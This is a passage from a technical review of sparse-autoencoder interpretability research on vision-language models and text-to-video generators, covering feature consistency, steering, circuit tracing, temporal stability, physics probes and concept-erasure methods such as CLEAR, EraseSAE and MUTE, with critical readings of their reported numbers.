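| Consistent among multimodal, structured | 33.7% | 36.6% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| Multimodal and consistent, ordinary | 22.7% | 25.2% | 21.9% | 20.2% |
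| Multimodal and consistent, structured | 24.3% | 17.6% | 14.1% | 17.5% |

Consistency improved at every layer among the features that remained multimodal, as Liao and colleagues emphasise. But far fewer features remained multimodal, so the share of all identifiable features with one concept for both modalities fell at three of the four layers. The penalties seem to turn many mixed features into purely visual ones, which may make the visual features cleaner but doesn't give the dictionary more concepts that images and text share.

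Even in the ordinary SAE, about two-thirds of the features that respond to both images and text have no consistent meaning across the two. In the structured SAE, one feature responds to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text. If an engineer found that feature by searching captions, steering it would have unexpected effects.

### Filtering training data

Lou and colleagues used the agreement between images and text for a practical purpose, which was to choose training examples. For each feature k, they took the five text tokens and the five visual tokens that activated it most, and compared their representations in order of strength:

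$$\omega_k=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(t_i,v_i)$$

An example's score is the sum of ω over the features it activates. The researchers trained models on the highest-scoring examples from sets of human or automated preferences between answers, then graded the models' answers on LLaVA-Bench, a set of questions about pictures. A simpler filter, called co-occurrence, counts the features active on both text and image tokens.

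| Model and dataset | Filter | Data kept | Score | Relative to all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Align-Anything | Co-occurrence | 50% | 108.17 | 115% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Align-Anything | Similarity | 20% | 104.20 | 108% |
| Chameleon-7B, Align-Anything | Similarity | 70% | 52.13 | 120% |
| Chameleon-7B, RLAIF-V | Similarity | 10% | 54.23 | 125% |

The first two rows can't both be right, because they imply scores of about 94 and about 96.5 for the same model trained on all the data. With the higher score, the gain in the first row would be 12%. The table also lists the filters' best result from a range of proportions, which overstates their benefit.

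The filters generally beat a random selection of the same size, so the features contain some information about which examples are useful. It is less clear whether that information concerns agreement between images and text. The similarity score is a sum, so it is also higher for examples that activate many features, and counting active features generally beat random selection too. An earlier filter reached a slightly higher peak but needs an extra trained model, so the advantage of Lou and colleagues' method is mainly convenience.

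### Borrowing names from a text dictionary

Public SAEs for language models already come with names for their features. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* that training Gemma Scope, a collection of such SAEs, took about 20% of the computing power used for GPT-3, so adapting it to images would require a lot of computation. Their method, VISTA, keeps the SAE dictionary fixed and changes the visual tokens to fit it.

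VISTA keeps the vision encoder, the language model and its text SAEs fixed and trains only the projection layer. The loss is

$$L=L_{CE}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\|\mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\|_2^2$$

where L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the answer, eˡ is a visual token's representation at layer l, SAEₗ is the text SAE for that layer, and M is the set of layers used. The second term is high when the SAE can't rebuild the visual token from text features. For example, if part of a token lies in a direction that no combination of text features can produce, training shrinks that part unless it helps enough with the answer.

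Kravets and colleagues took the three most active features at each layer and asked another model whether at least one of their names described something in the image. With Gemma-2-2B as the language model and DINOv2 as the vision encoder, the extra term roughly tripled the rate of matches on average over the layers. In models trained without the extra term, visual tokens came to resemble text only in the last layers of Gemma and in no layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B.

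The restriction had a modest effect on performance. Gemma-2-2B got slightly worse on most benchmarks, results for Gemma-2-9B depended on the encoder, and LLaMA-3.1-8B improved on most benchmarks with every encoder.

VISTA produces a new model, so like Qin and colleagues' Sparse CLIP, it can't explain a model already in use. It also avoids the problem of unnamed visual concepts. Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that a rare visual concept without its own text feature may activate a broader one. A texture that people recognise but have no word for has to be represented by some other text feature, or the projection layer has to discard it.

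The names help locate an object only if they belong to the right patches. For features that matched an object in the picture, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the most active token lay inside that object's bounding box. With Gemma-2-2B, it did in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2 and 70.2% for I-JEPA, both trained without captions, but in only 20.1% for CLIP. CLIP did better with larger language models but remained well behind. CLIP's training compares whole images with captions, so little in it pushes a patch's token to represent only what is in that patch. In a model with a CLIP encoder, a "cat" feature on a patch of sofa may therefore mean only that a cat is somewhere in the picture.

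Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, used a related idea to connect DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna-7B. One sparse encoder processes image patches and text, and its training rewards features that respond to matching images and captions. The resulting model mentioned objects that weren't in the picture in 9.1% of its captions, compared with 11.3% for a connector in the style of LLaVA-1.5. A shared sparse code can therefore be useful for building a model, but a lower error rate doesn't show whether the code's features match concepts.

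### Changing what the model writes

To test steering, Zhang and colleagues gave LLaVA-NeXT a white image, asked what the image showed, and strengthened 100 features for objects, one at a time. Only 11 changed the answer. The researchers suggest that the effect depends heavily on the prompt and that other features may suppress it.

Their successful examples are more striking, but they selected them from many more attempts. A feature for eating turned a story about Alice and Bob into one about greed, and a feature for chairs produced a story about a chairman. The chairman story suggests that, at this late layer, the feature is tied to the word "chair" as much as to the furniture, which is a reason to test a visual feature's name on text as well.

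Zhang and colleagues also traced the causes of a wrong answer. LLaVA answered "yes" to a question that depended on Bolivia being on a map, although the map didn't show it. They estimated how much switching off each feature at each token would change the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no", using the same kind of approximation as Dreyer and colleagues' attribution score. The most influential features on the image were on the map's legend and country names, so LLaVA was using the relevant parts of the picture. But the word "Bolivia" in the question contributed the most to "yes". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on prior knowledge about Bolivia instead of on the map.

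They corrected the answer by strengthening either a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs or a feature for "Los". They think that features for printed text draw the model's attention back to the image. That is possible, but a strong disturbance of almost any kind might also make a model less confident. In a test on 100 questions designed to cause such errors, strengthening one feature improved nine answers, worsened two and left 89 unchanged. This is weak evidence that the feature helps, because a split at least as uneven as nine to two would occur about 6.5% of the time if the feature were equally likely to improve or worsen an answer.

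Kravets and colleagues obtained much larger effects with VISTA. In 100 photographs, they selected the patches that showed one object and either subtracted the direction of its text feature or added the direction for another object. A language model graded the new description, giving 2 points if the edit succeeded without invented details, 1 if it succeeded with them, and 0 if it failed. The table shows the average scores for Gemma-2-2B and for two methods that steer CLIP itself.

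| Method | Encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on CLIP, applied to the whole image | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| SAE on CLIP's patches | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Text features without VISTA's training | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Text features with VISTA's training | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Text features with VISTA's training | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The abstract reports improvements of 35% and 47% over methods that steer the vision encoder, but those figures compare VISTA on DINOv2 with other methods on CLIP. On CLIP, VISTA scored well below both of them, so its lead depends on the better encoder. The third and fourth rows are stronger evidence because they use the same encoder and differ only in whether the training was used. Text features usually worked with that training but barely affected the visual tokens without it.

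Removal often had side effects. Of the 100 descriptions, 47 omitted the removed object without inventing anything, and 49 omitted it but added something that wasn't there. After a cat on a couch was removed, for instance, the model described a person sitting on the couch. Subtracting a direction leaves patches that resemble neither a cat nor an empty couch, and the language model still generates a description from them.

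Another concern is that adding "dog" inside a language model could make it write "dog" without treating the image patches as a picture of one. Kravets and colleagues compared their method with steering only the text tokens, and report that the effect comes from the visual tokens.

### Following a concept across layers

Early work on this problem identified which layers mattered rather than where concepts were encoded. In 2024, Basu and colleagues applied causal tracing to visual question answering and found that early layers mattered more when an image was present.

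Separate SAEs at several layers give a rough picture of how the encoded concepts change from layer to layer. Liao and colleagues found visual labels such as "fluffy" and "vehicle" at layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL, "airport" and "stadium" at layer 10, and details such as "beak" and "torso" at layer 15. Such lists can't show whether "fluffy" at layer 5 helps to activate "beak" at layer 15, or whether either one affects the model's answer.

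Transcoders can provide those links, as in Mazur and colleagues' work on FLUX.1. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a transcoder for each layer of Gemma-3-4b-it, a multimodal model with about four billion parameters. For a single prompt, the method builds an attribution graph like those for FLUX.1, but ending in the logits of possible next words. Human experts then work out the final circuit from the graph.

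Such a graph connects patches of the image to words in the answer, which an SAE at one layer does not. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that nouns and adjectives in captions depend on a small number of image regions, linked to the words by structured paths. One would hope to see this if the model bases its captions on the image.

A graph explains one prompt, and the circuit that experts find in it depends partly on their judgement. Its links are estimates that researchers have to confirm by changing the model. For example, if a graph for the beach photograph linked a wave feature to the word "swimming", suppressing that feature should make "swimming" less likely, and suppressing equally active features on other patches should not. In FLUX.1, the graphs' predictions of such effects were informative but often wrong for smaller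 effects, and there is little reason to expect that effects in multimodal language models will be easier to predict.

### Small open models and frontier models

The measurements in this section come from open models with two to nine billion parameters. The main evidence from a frontier model is an older result from 2024, when Anthropic reported that features learned from text in Claude 3 Sonnet also responded to images.

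Anthropic's finding is compatible with Lou and colleagues' failures with text SAEs, because a text feature for a landmark can respond to photographs of it even if the text dictionary as a whole reconstructs visual tokens badly. The finding suggests that some concepts have similar directions in images and text in a large model, but it doesn't measure how much visual information a text dictionary would miss.

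Outside researchers can't measure that because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. It is also unclear which small model would better predict Claude's results. Text SAEs at least kept their features sparse on LLaVA-NeXT, which attaches a vision encoder to an already trained language model, but they failed on Chameleon, which processes image tokens and words in one network. So results for a frontier model could depend on how its developer combined vision with language, as well as on its size.

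## What do text-to-video generators require, and what has been found?

Recent text-to-video generators such as CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan are diffusion transformers whose attention layers connect patches in different frames. Separating the concepts in such a model raises several problems that don't arise with still images.

For the prompt "a woman opens a red door", a "door" feature is useful only if it stays on the door while the door swings and the camera moves. If the feature is active in only some frames, suppressing it will remove the door from those frames and leave it in the others. Motion is a different problem, because a single frame of a half-open door doesn't show whether the woman is opening or closing it. A method that decomposes one frame at a time can find "opening" only if the generator has already encoded that motion in the frame's vectors.

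The vectors also change meaning as the model removes noise. Yeung and colleagues, among others, adapted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to handle this change in image generators. In a video generator, a feature has to keep its meaning across both the denoising steps and the frames.

There is also far more data. A generator works on a compressed version of the clip, and *MotionEnhancer* (2026) gives the number of visual tokens in CogVideoX-1.5 as the number of compressed frames times their height and width. With 1,024 patches per frame, 20 compressed frames and 50 denoising steps, one layer produces

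$$1{,}024\times 20\times 50=1{,}024{,}000$$

vectors for a single clip. That is 80 times as many as one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces for a picture. If each vector has 3,000 numbers of two bytes each, they take up about 6 gigabytes. Only 375 such clips would yield the 384 million vectors on which Surkov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs, but those vectors came from 1.5 million prompts. Neighbouring frames and steps are so similar that 375 clips would cover far fewer concepts. A researcher therefore has to keep a small sample from each of many clips, and a sample of isolated vectors loses the order of the frames.

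In 2025, Joseph and colleagues named high computing costs and a lack of tools as the main obstacles to this research. Their Prisma library could load two video encoders, but the SAEs they released with it were for the image encoders CLIP and DINO.

### Keeping a feature stable across frames

Much of the work so far concerns encoders, which interpret existing videos in a single pass and have no denoising steps. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) introduces what it calls the first algorithm for concept discovery in video transformers. It finds concepts that several models share, including some in the later layers that track objects. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) compares how a 12-layer video transformer processes pairs of contrasting videos, and reports that MLPs in the middle layers assemble the signal for an action's outcome.

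Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) describe *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* as the first systematic study of SAEs on video representations. They trained SAEs on the image encoder DINOv2 and on VideoMAE, which learned from video. Most of their clips show hands doing things to objects, such as pushing something from left to right.

An ordinary TopK SAE found features that looked interpretable, including one for flat surfaces and one for pushing something off a table. But the features flickered from frame to frame, with an average correlation between consecutive frames of 0.277, compared with 0.435 for DINOv2's own activations. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute this to the TopK step, which keeps only the 64 strongest features per patch. If the 64th has a strength of 0.31 and the 65th has 0.30, a tiny change in the picture can swap them, and the one that falls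 to 65th is set to zero.

Their remedy is an extra loss, similar to the one that trains CLIP. If z is the list of feature activations for patch p in frame t, the loss is

$$L_{temp}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_{t,p},z_{t+1,p})/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_{t,p},z_{t+1,j})/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and τ controls how sharply the loss separates right and wrong matches. It is low when a patch's features resemble those at the same position in the next frame more than they resemble the features of other patches. In some versions, the team also required a fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, which they call Matryoshka grouping. The table shows results for DINOv2. The last column is the accuracy of a linear classifier that identifies the action.

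| Representation | Explained variance | Correlation between frames | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| With temporal loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| With temporal loss and grouping | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for stability | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The temporal loss alone recovered only about a seventh of the lost correlation and reduced the explained variance by nearly a third. Most of the gain appeared when grouping was added. None of the five variants compared used grouping without a contrastive loss, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the temporal loss. Smoothing the features after training was not an adequate substitute, because it cut action accuracy to about 8% or less and, in two of the three attempts, also lowered the correlation.

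A higher correlation isn't always better, because the loss compares the same position in consecutive frames, not the same object. If a hand moves from one patch to the next, the loss encourages the SAE to keep the "hand" feature active on the patch the hand has left. Dokme and Vishwanath acknowledge this limitation and suggest it explains their weaker results on Kinetics-400, a dataset with more camera movement. There, the standard SAE lowered action accuracy from 33.3% to 28.3%, and the temporal loss raised it only to 30.5%. Matching patches by their measured movement might solve the problem, but would require another model.

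Action accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the features are right. When the team froze the feature directions at random values and trained only the encoder, accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 19.7% for a learned dictionary. They found a similar weakness in the monosemanticity score, which depends on the encoder used to measure how similar the clips are. When each encoder was used on its own clips, VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's between 0.32 and 0.37. When CLIP was used instead, both scored about 0.68.

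DINOv2 was trained on images, so the table is mainly evidence about keeping objects and scenes stable. It doesn't show that an SAE can find a feature for motion.

### Speed, direction and physical possibility

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on motion itself. A world model learns how scenes develop so that it can predict what comes next. The researchers trained probes on every layer of two families of video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2.

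One probe had to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. Each impossible video was identical to its possible counterpart up to a certain frame. In V-JEPA 2, the probe's accuracy rose from roughly chance to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined, so an SAE trained only on the final layer could miss much of this information.

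Other probes used artificial videos of a rolling ball with known speed and direction. Speed and the size of the acceleration could be decoded from the earliest layers, but direction only from the same one-third point onward. When the researchers suppressed short-range attention in the layers around that point, the direction probe's R² fell from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy on impossible events fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed. Both abilities therefore seem to depend on the same attention heads.

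In the model's representation, information about whether an event is possible is largely separable from information about direction of motion and speed. Only 7–13% of the subspace for judging possibility overlapped with the subspace for direction, and less than 3% overlapped with the one for speed. The model therefore does not appear to reuse its representation of direction to decide whether an event is possible.

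However, the model can encode a single variable along many vectors. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for direction, removed the vector it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. Probes for direction failed only after 40 to 50 vectors had been removed, and probes for physical possibility after about 20. Some of these vectors may be redundant copies that the model doesn't need. Steering along one vector left the decoded direction more than 80° from the target, close to the 90° average error of a random guess. Steering along all of them brought the error below 0.5°. Because the researchers measured the error with probes, this shows that steering controls what a probe decodes, but not whether it controls the model's predictions.

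Different neurons respond to different directions of movement, and together they cover the full circle. An SAE trained on such a model might divide the circle into several features at arbitrary points, like the hues in the earlier example. Suppressing one "moving left" feature would then probably have little effect. Joseph and colleagues warn that diffusion models may represent motion differently, partly because they spread their computation over many denoising steps.

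### Choosing a layer for erasure

Work on generators has concentrated on concept erasure. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) argues that each concept is easiest to separate at a particular depth. Its method, CLEAR, trains an SAE and searches for the best layer at the same time. The layers it searches are in the text-to-video diffusion model's T5 text encoder, which processes the prompt before the video network starts. The SAE's features therefore aren't tied to any frame or any position in the picture.

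For each concept, a language model writes pairs of prompts with and without it, such as a stunt performer in the desert with and without a parachute. CLEAR prefers layers where features that are inactive for the second set make up more of the total activation. At the chosen layer, it subtracts

$$\gamma\,W_{dec}(f\odot m),\qquad m_i=1-\frac{\bar f_i^{\,neg}}{\max_k \bar f_k^{\,neg}}$$

where f holds the prompt's feature activations, f̄ⁿᵉᵍ their averages over prompts without the concept, and γ the strength. If "desert" has an average of 1.6 and the highest average is 2.0, the "desert" feature gets a weight of 0.2. The "parachute" feature is inactive in those prompts and gets a weight of 1. But a "trumpet" feature that never appeared in them also gets a weight of 1, so the formula would subtract it if a user later asked for a trumpet. A test on unrelated prompts would show how much damage this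 does.

On Wan2.2-5B, CLEAR reduced the share of frames containing the unwanted object from 61.8% to 12.8%, averaged over ten kinds of object. T2VUnlearning, which retrains the generator, reduced it to 24.5%. On CogVideoX-2B, the two methods were almost equal, at 7.1% and 7.4%, but CLEAR's videos had better image quality.

The evidence for the layer search is weaker. For parachutes, CLEAR chose block 6, close to block 8, the best in a coarse manual search. For a breed of dog, it chose block 2, while the manual search chose block 12, which removed the dog completely. For nudity, CLEAR chose block 18, which left slightly more nudity than the layer chosen by a search guided only by reconstruction (10.9% against 9.4%) but gave higher image quality. A separate layer-by-layer test gives 32.9% for block 18, perhaps because the settings differed.

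Xie and colleagues also compared the SAE with a simple steering vector, the average difference between the activations for the two sets of prompts. The SAE left nudity in 11.1% of frames, compared with 24.5% for the vector, but its videos matched their prompts less well (0.175, compared with 0.199 for the vector). At a lower strength, the SAE left nudity in 28.4% of frames and scored 0.194 for prompt match, which is worse than the vector on both measures. These results don't establish that the sparse features separate the concept better than the vector does.

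### EraseSAE

Wang, Li and colleagues (*EraseSAE*, 2026) applied SAEs to the video networks of CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo. They say that nobody had previously studied SAEs in text-to-video diffusion models, which is plausible only if we exclude CLEAR, which applied an SAE to the text encoder.

Their SAE has two branches. A context branch is meant to represent the scene, and a concept branch has a separate group of features for each concept on a list. To train them, the method first needs to know where the concept is. It takes the generator's attention maps for the concept's name and turns them into a mask M, which is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere. If X is the activation and X_ctx and X_cpt are the outputs of the two branches, the main losses are, leaving out their weights,

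$$L_{ctx}=\frac{\|(1-M)\odot(X_{ctx}-X)\|^2}{\sum(1-M)}+\frac{\|M\odot X_{ctx}\|^2}{\sum M}$$

$$L_{cpt}=\frac{\|M\odot(X_{ctx}+X_{cpt}-X)\|^2}{\sum M}$$

The first loss trains the context branch to rebuild the background and output nothing where the concept is. The second leaves the concept branch to rebuild that area. Another penalty discourages a concept's features from activating outside the mask or for other concepts.

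After training, the method chooses features by contrast. It averages each feature's activation over the masked area for the target concept (μ), and compares this with μ_base, the feature's highest average for the background or any other concept on the list:

$$S=\mu\cdot\max\!\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\mu}{\mu_{base}}\Big)$$

A feature that averages 0.8 for one celebrity and at most 0.2 for anything else scores 0.8 × log 4 ≈ 1.11. If another celebrity activates it at 0.7, the score drops to about 0.11. The method also discards features that are active in too few examples.

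At every denoising step, the selected features produce a new mask, limited to areas that the context branch doesn't treat as background. The generator changes its noise prediction only inside this mask, moving it away from the original prompt and towards a prompt that describes a safe alternative.

| Result | CogVideoX-5B | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, original model | 28.3% | 68.1% |
| Nudity, T2VUnlearning | 2.9% | 10.9% |
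| Nudity, EraseSAE | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| Target celebrity recognised, original model | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| Target celebrity recognised, EraseSAE | 8.0% | 19.2% |
| Other celebrities recognised, EraseSAE | 58.6% | 61.5% |

The abstract's claim of a 34.5% improvement in erasure comes from the fall from 10.9% to 7.1% on HunyuanVideo. On CogVideoX, the improvement is about 9%, but EraseSAE has a clearer advantage there in preserving the rest of the video. On a scale where 100 means no change, its videos scored 75.0 for similarity to the originals, and no other method scored above 47.1. On HunyuanVideo, its lead was smaller, 65.7 against 60.7. EraseSAE also left the least nudity in videos generated from prompts designed to get around such defences.

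### Does EraseSAE discover concepts?

Someone chooses the concepts for the concept branch, the attention maps show where they are, and each concept has its own reserved features before training starts. The branch therefore doesn't discover concepts as an ordinary SAE might. SAeUron, by contrast, trains its SAE on an image generator without labels and looks for the relevant features afterwards. The context branch has no list of concepts and might discover some, but Wang and colleagues use it to represent the background and don't name its features.

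They present a purity score as evidence that the concept features are monosemantic. On average, 76% of the activation of a celebrity's selected features came from that celebrity, compared with 37% for an ordinary linear SAE. Features that responded equally to all five people would score 20%. The features do separate the five people, but training penalised each celebrity's features for responding to the other four, and the score doesn't show what else might activate them.

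The team also tried different ways of using the features to remove nudity on HunyuanVideo:

| Intervention | Nudity | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | – |
| Subtract the concept's features | 51.3% | 62.3 |
| Set all activations inside the mask to zero | 6.6% | 53.5 |
| Guide the model away from the concept inside the mask | 7.1% | 65.7 |

The most direct test of whether the features contain the concept is to subtract them, which removed only about a quarter of the nudity. Other layers may have restored it, so this doesn't prove that the features are wrong. But the finished method uses the features to choose where to intervene, and a second prompt to supply the replacement. The main experiments lack two controls that would help to show what the SAE contributes, one using the original attention maps as masks and the other applying the same guidance without a mask. A linear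 SAE with the same guidance did do worse, leaving 12.8%.

The program also processes each frame as if it were a separate picture, with convolutions that cover only the frame's height and width. The generator's attention has already mixed information between frames, so a frame's activation could contain information about motion, but the SAE can't compute motion by comparing frames. The only loss that connects frames discourages changes in the context branch. Nudity and a famous face are recognisable in a still picture, and the nudity detector checks one frame at a time. EraseSAE is therefore good evidence that a supervised SAE can locate a chosen visual concept in a clip, but it doesn't test whether an SAE can locate motion.

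### The search for motion in generators

Several studies have looked for motion in attention instead. In *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2026) examined individual heads in CogVideoX. For each patch, they found the patch in another frame to which a head attends most, and treated the difference in position as movement. If a patch in column 10 attends most to column 12 of the next frame, the estimated movement is two columns to the right. Estimates from some heads matched the movement measured by a separate program much better than estimates from others, and the researchers used the better heads to transfer motion from one video to another. Such a head tracks where things go and can follow a running horse or a turning car, so finding it doesn't separate "running" from "turning".

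Attention patterns can also look meaningful without having a known effect. In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) tracked every attention head that connects frames while they trained versions of the Open-Sora generator. In most runs, between 4% and 13% of these heads came to focus on a few frames, often the current frame or its neighbours. They don't claim that these heads cause motion, and they found no effect from the intervention they planned in advance.

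*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) used interventions to look for heads that plan motion. It focused on the first five of 50 denoising steps, where, it reports, most of the planning happens. It also notes that isolating a part of the network's output that measures an object's movement is difficult, so even a successful intervention is hard to score.

*Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) came closest to separating individual motions, and did so without an SAE. Working with Wan2.1, Liu and Zhang first blanked out the verb in the prompt's vectors. This weakened pushing and biting considerably but had almost no effect on punching. They then removed the information about each frame's position in time, and the videos became almost static. That part of the model supports all movement, so changing it can't remove kicking alone.

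Their method, MUTE, runs the network with the prompt c and with c̃, in which an average vector replaces the verb's. At each step t, it takes the difference between the two predictions v for the noisy clip x,

$$d_t=v(x_t,t,c)-v(x_t,t,\tilde c)$$

and subtracts a multiple of it, mainly where it is large. Over 20 motions, this lowered a video model's score for the target motion by 1.24 on average, compared with 1.09 for VideoEraser, the best earlier method tested. In a blind comparison, 17 volunteers preferred MUTE's suppression in 57.9% of cases and VideoEraser's in 12.1%. On CogVideoX, however, the average score fell only from 0.90 to 0.61, and it rose for six of the 20 motions.

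In a test on five motions, a random direction of the same size had about two-thirds of MUTE's effect (1.19 against 1.84) and changed the picture less, so much of the suppression comes from disturbing the video. MUTE's default setting also changed the clips a lot. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.31, where 1 means identical. The examples show a person standing calmly instead of kicking, but the researchers didn't measure how well MUTE preserved other movements.

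MUTE's direction is also the effect of one word in one prompt at one step, rather than a stored feature that a researcher could look for in another clip. The method does nothing if the prompt doesn't contain the verb. None of these studies has found a learned feature in a generator that represents a particular motion regardless of what is moving.

Reversing a clip would help test whether a feature represents motion. A researcher could add noise to a video of a woman opening a door, run it through the generator's network, and repeat this with the frames in reverse order. Both versions contain the same woman, door and room, so a feature that is active in only one of them probably responds to motion. Suppressing that feature during generation should keep the door closed without removing the door or the woman.
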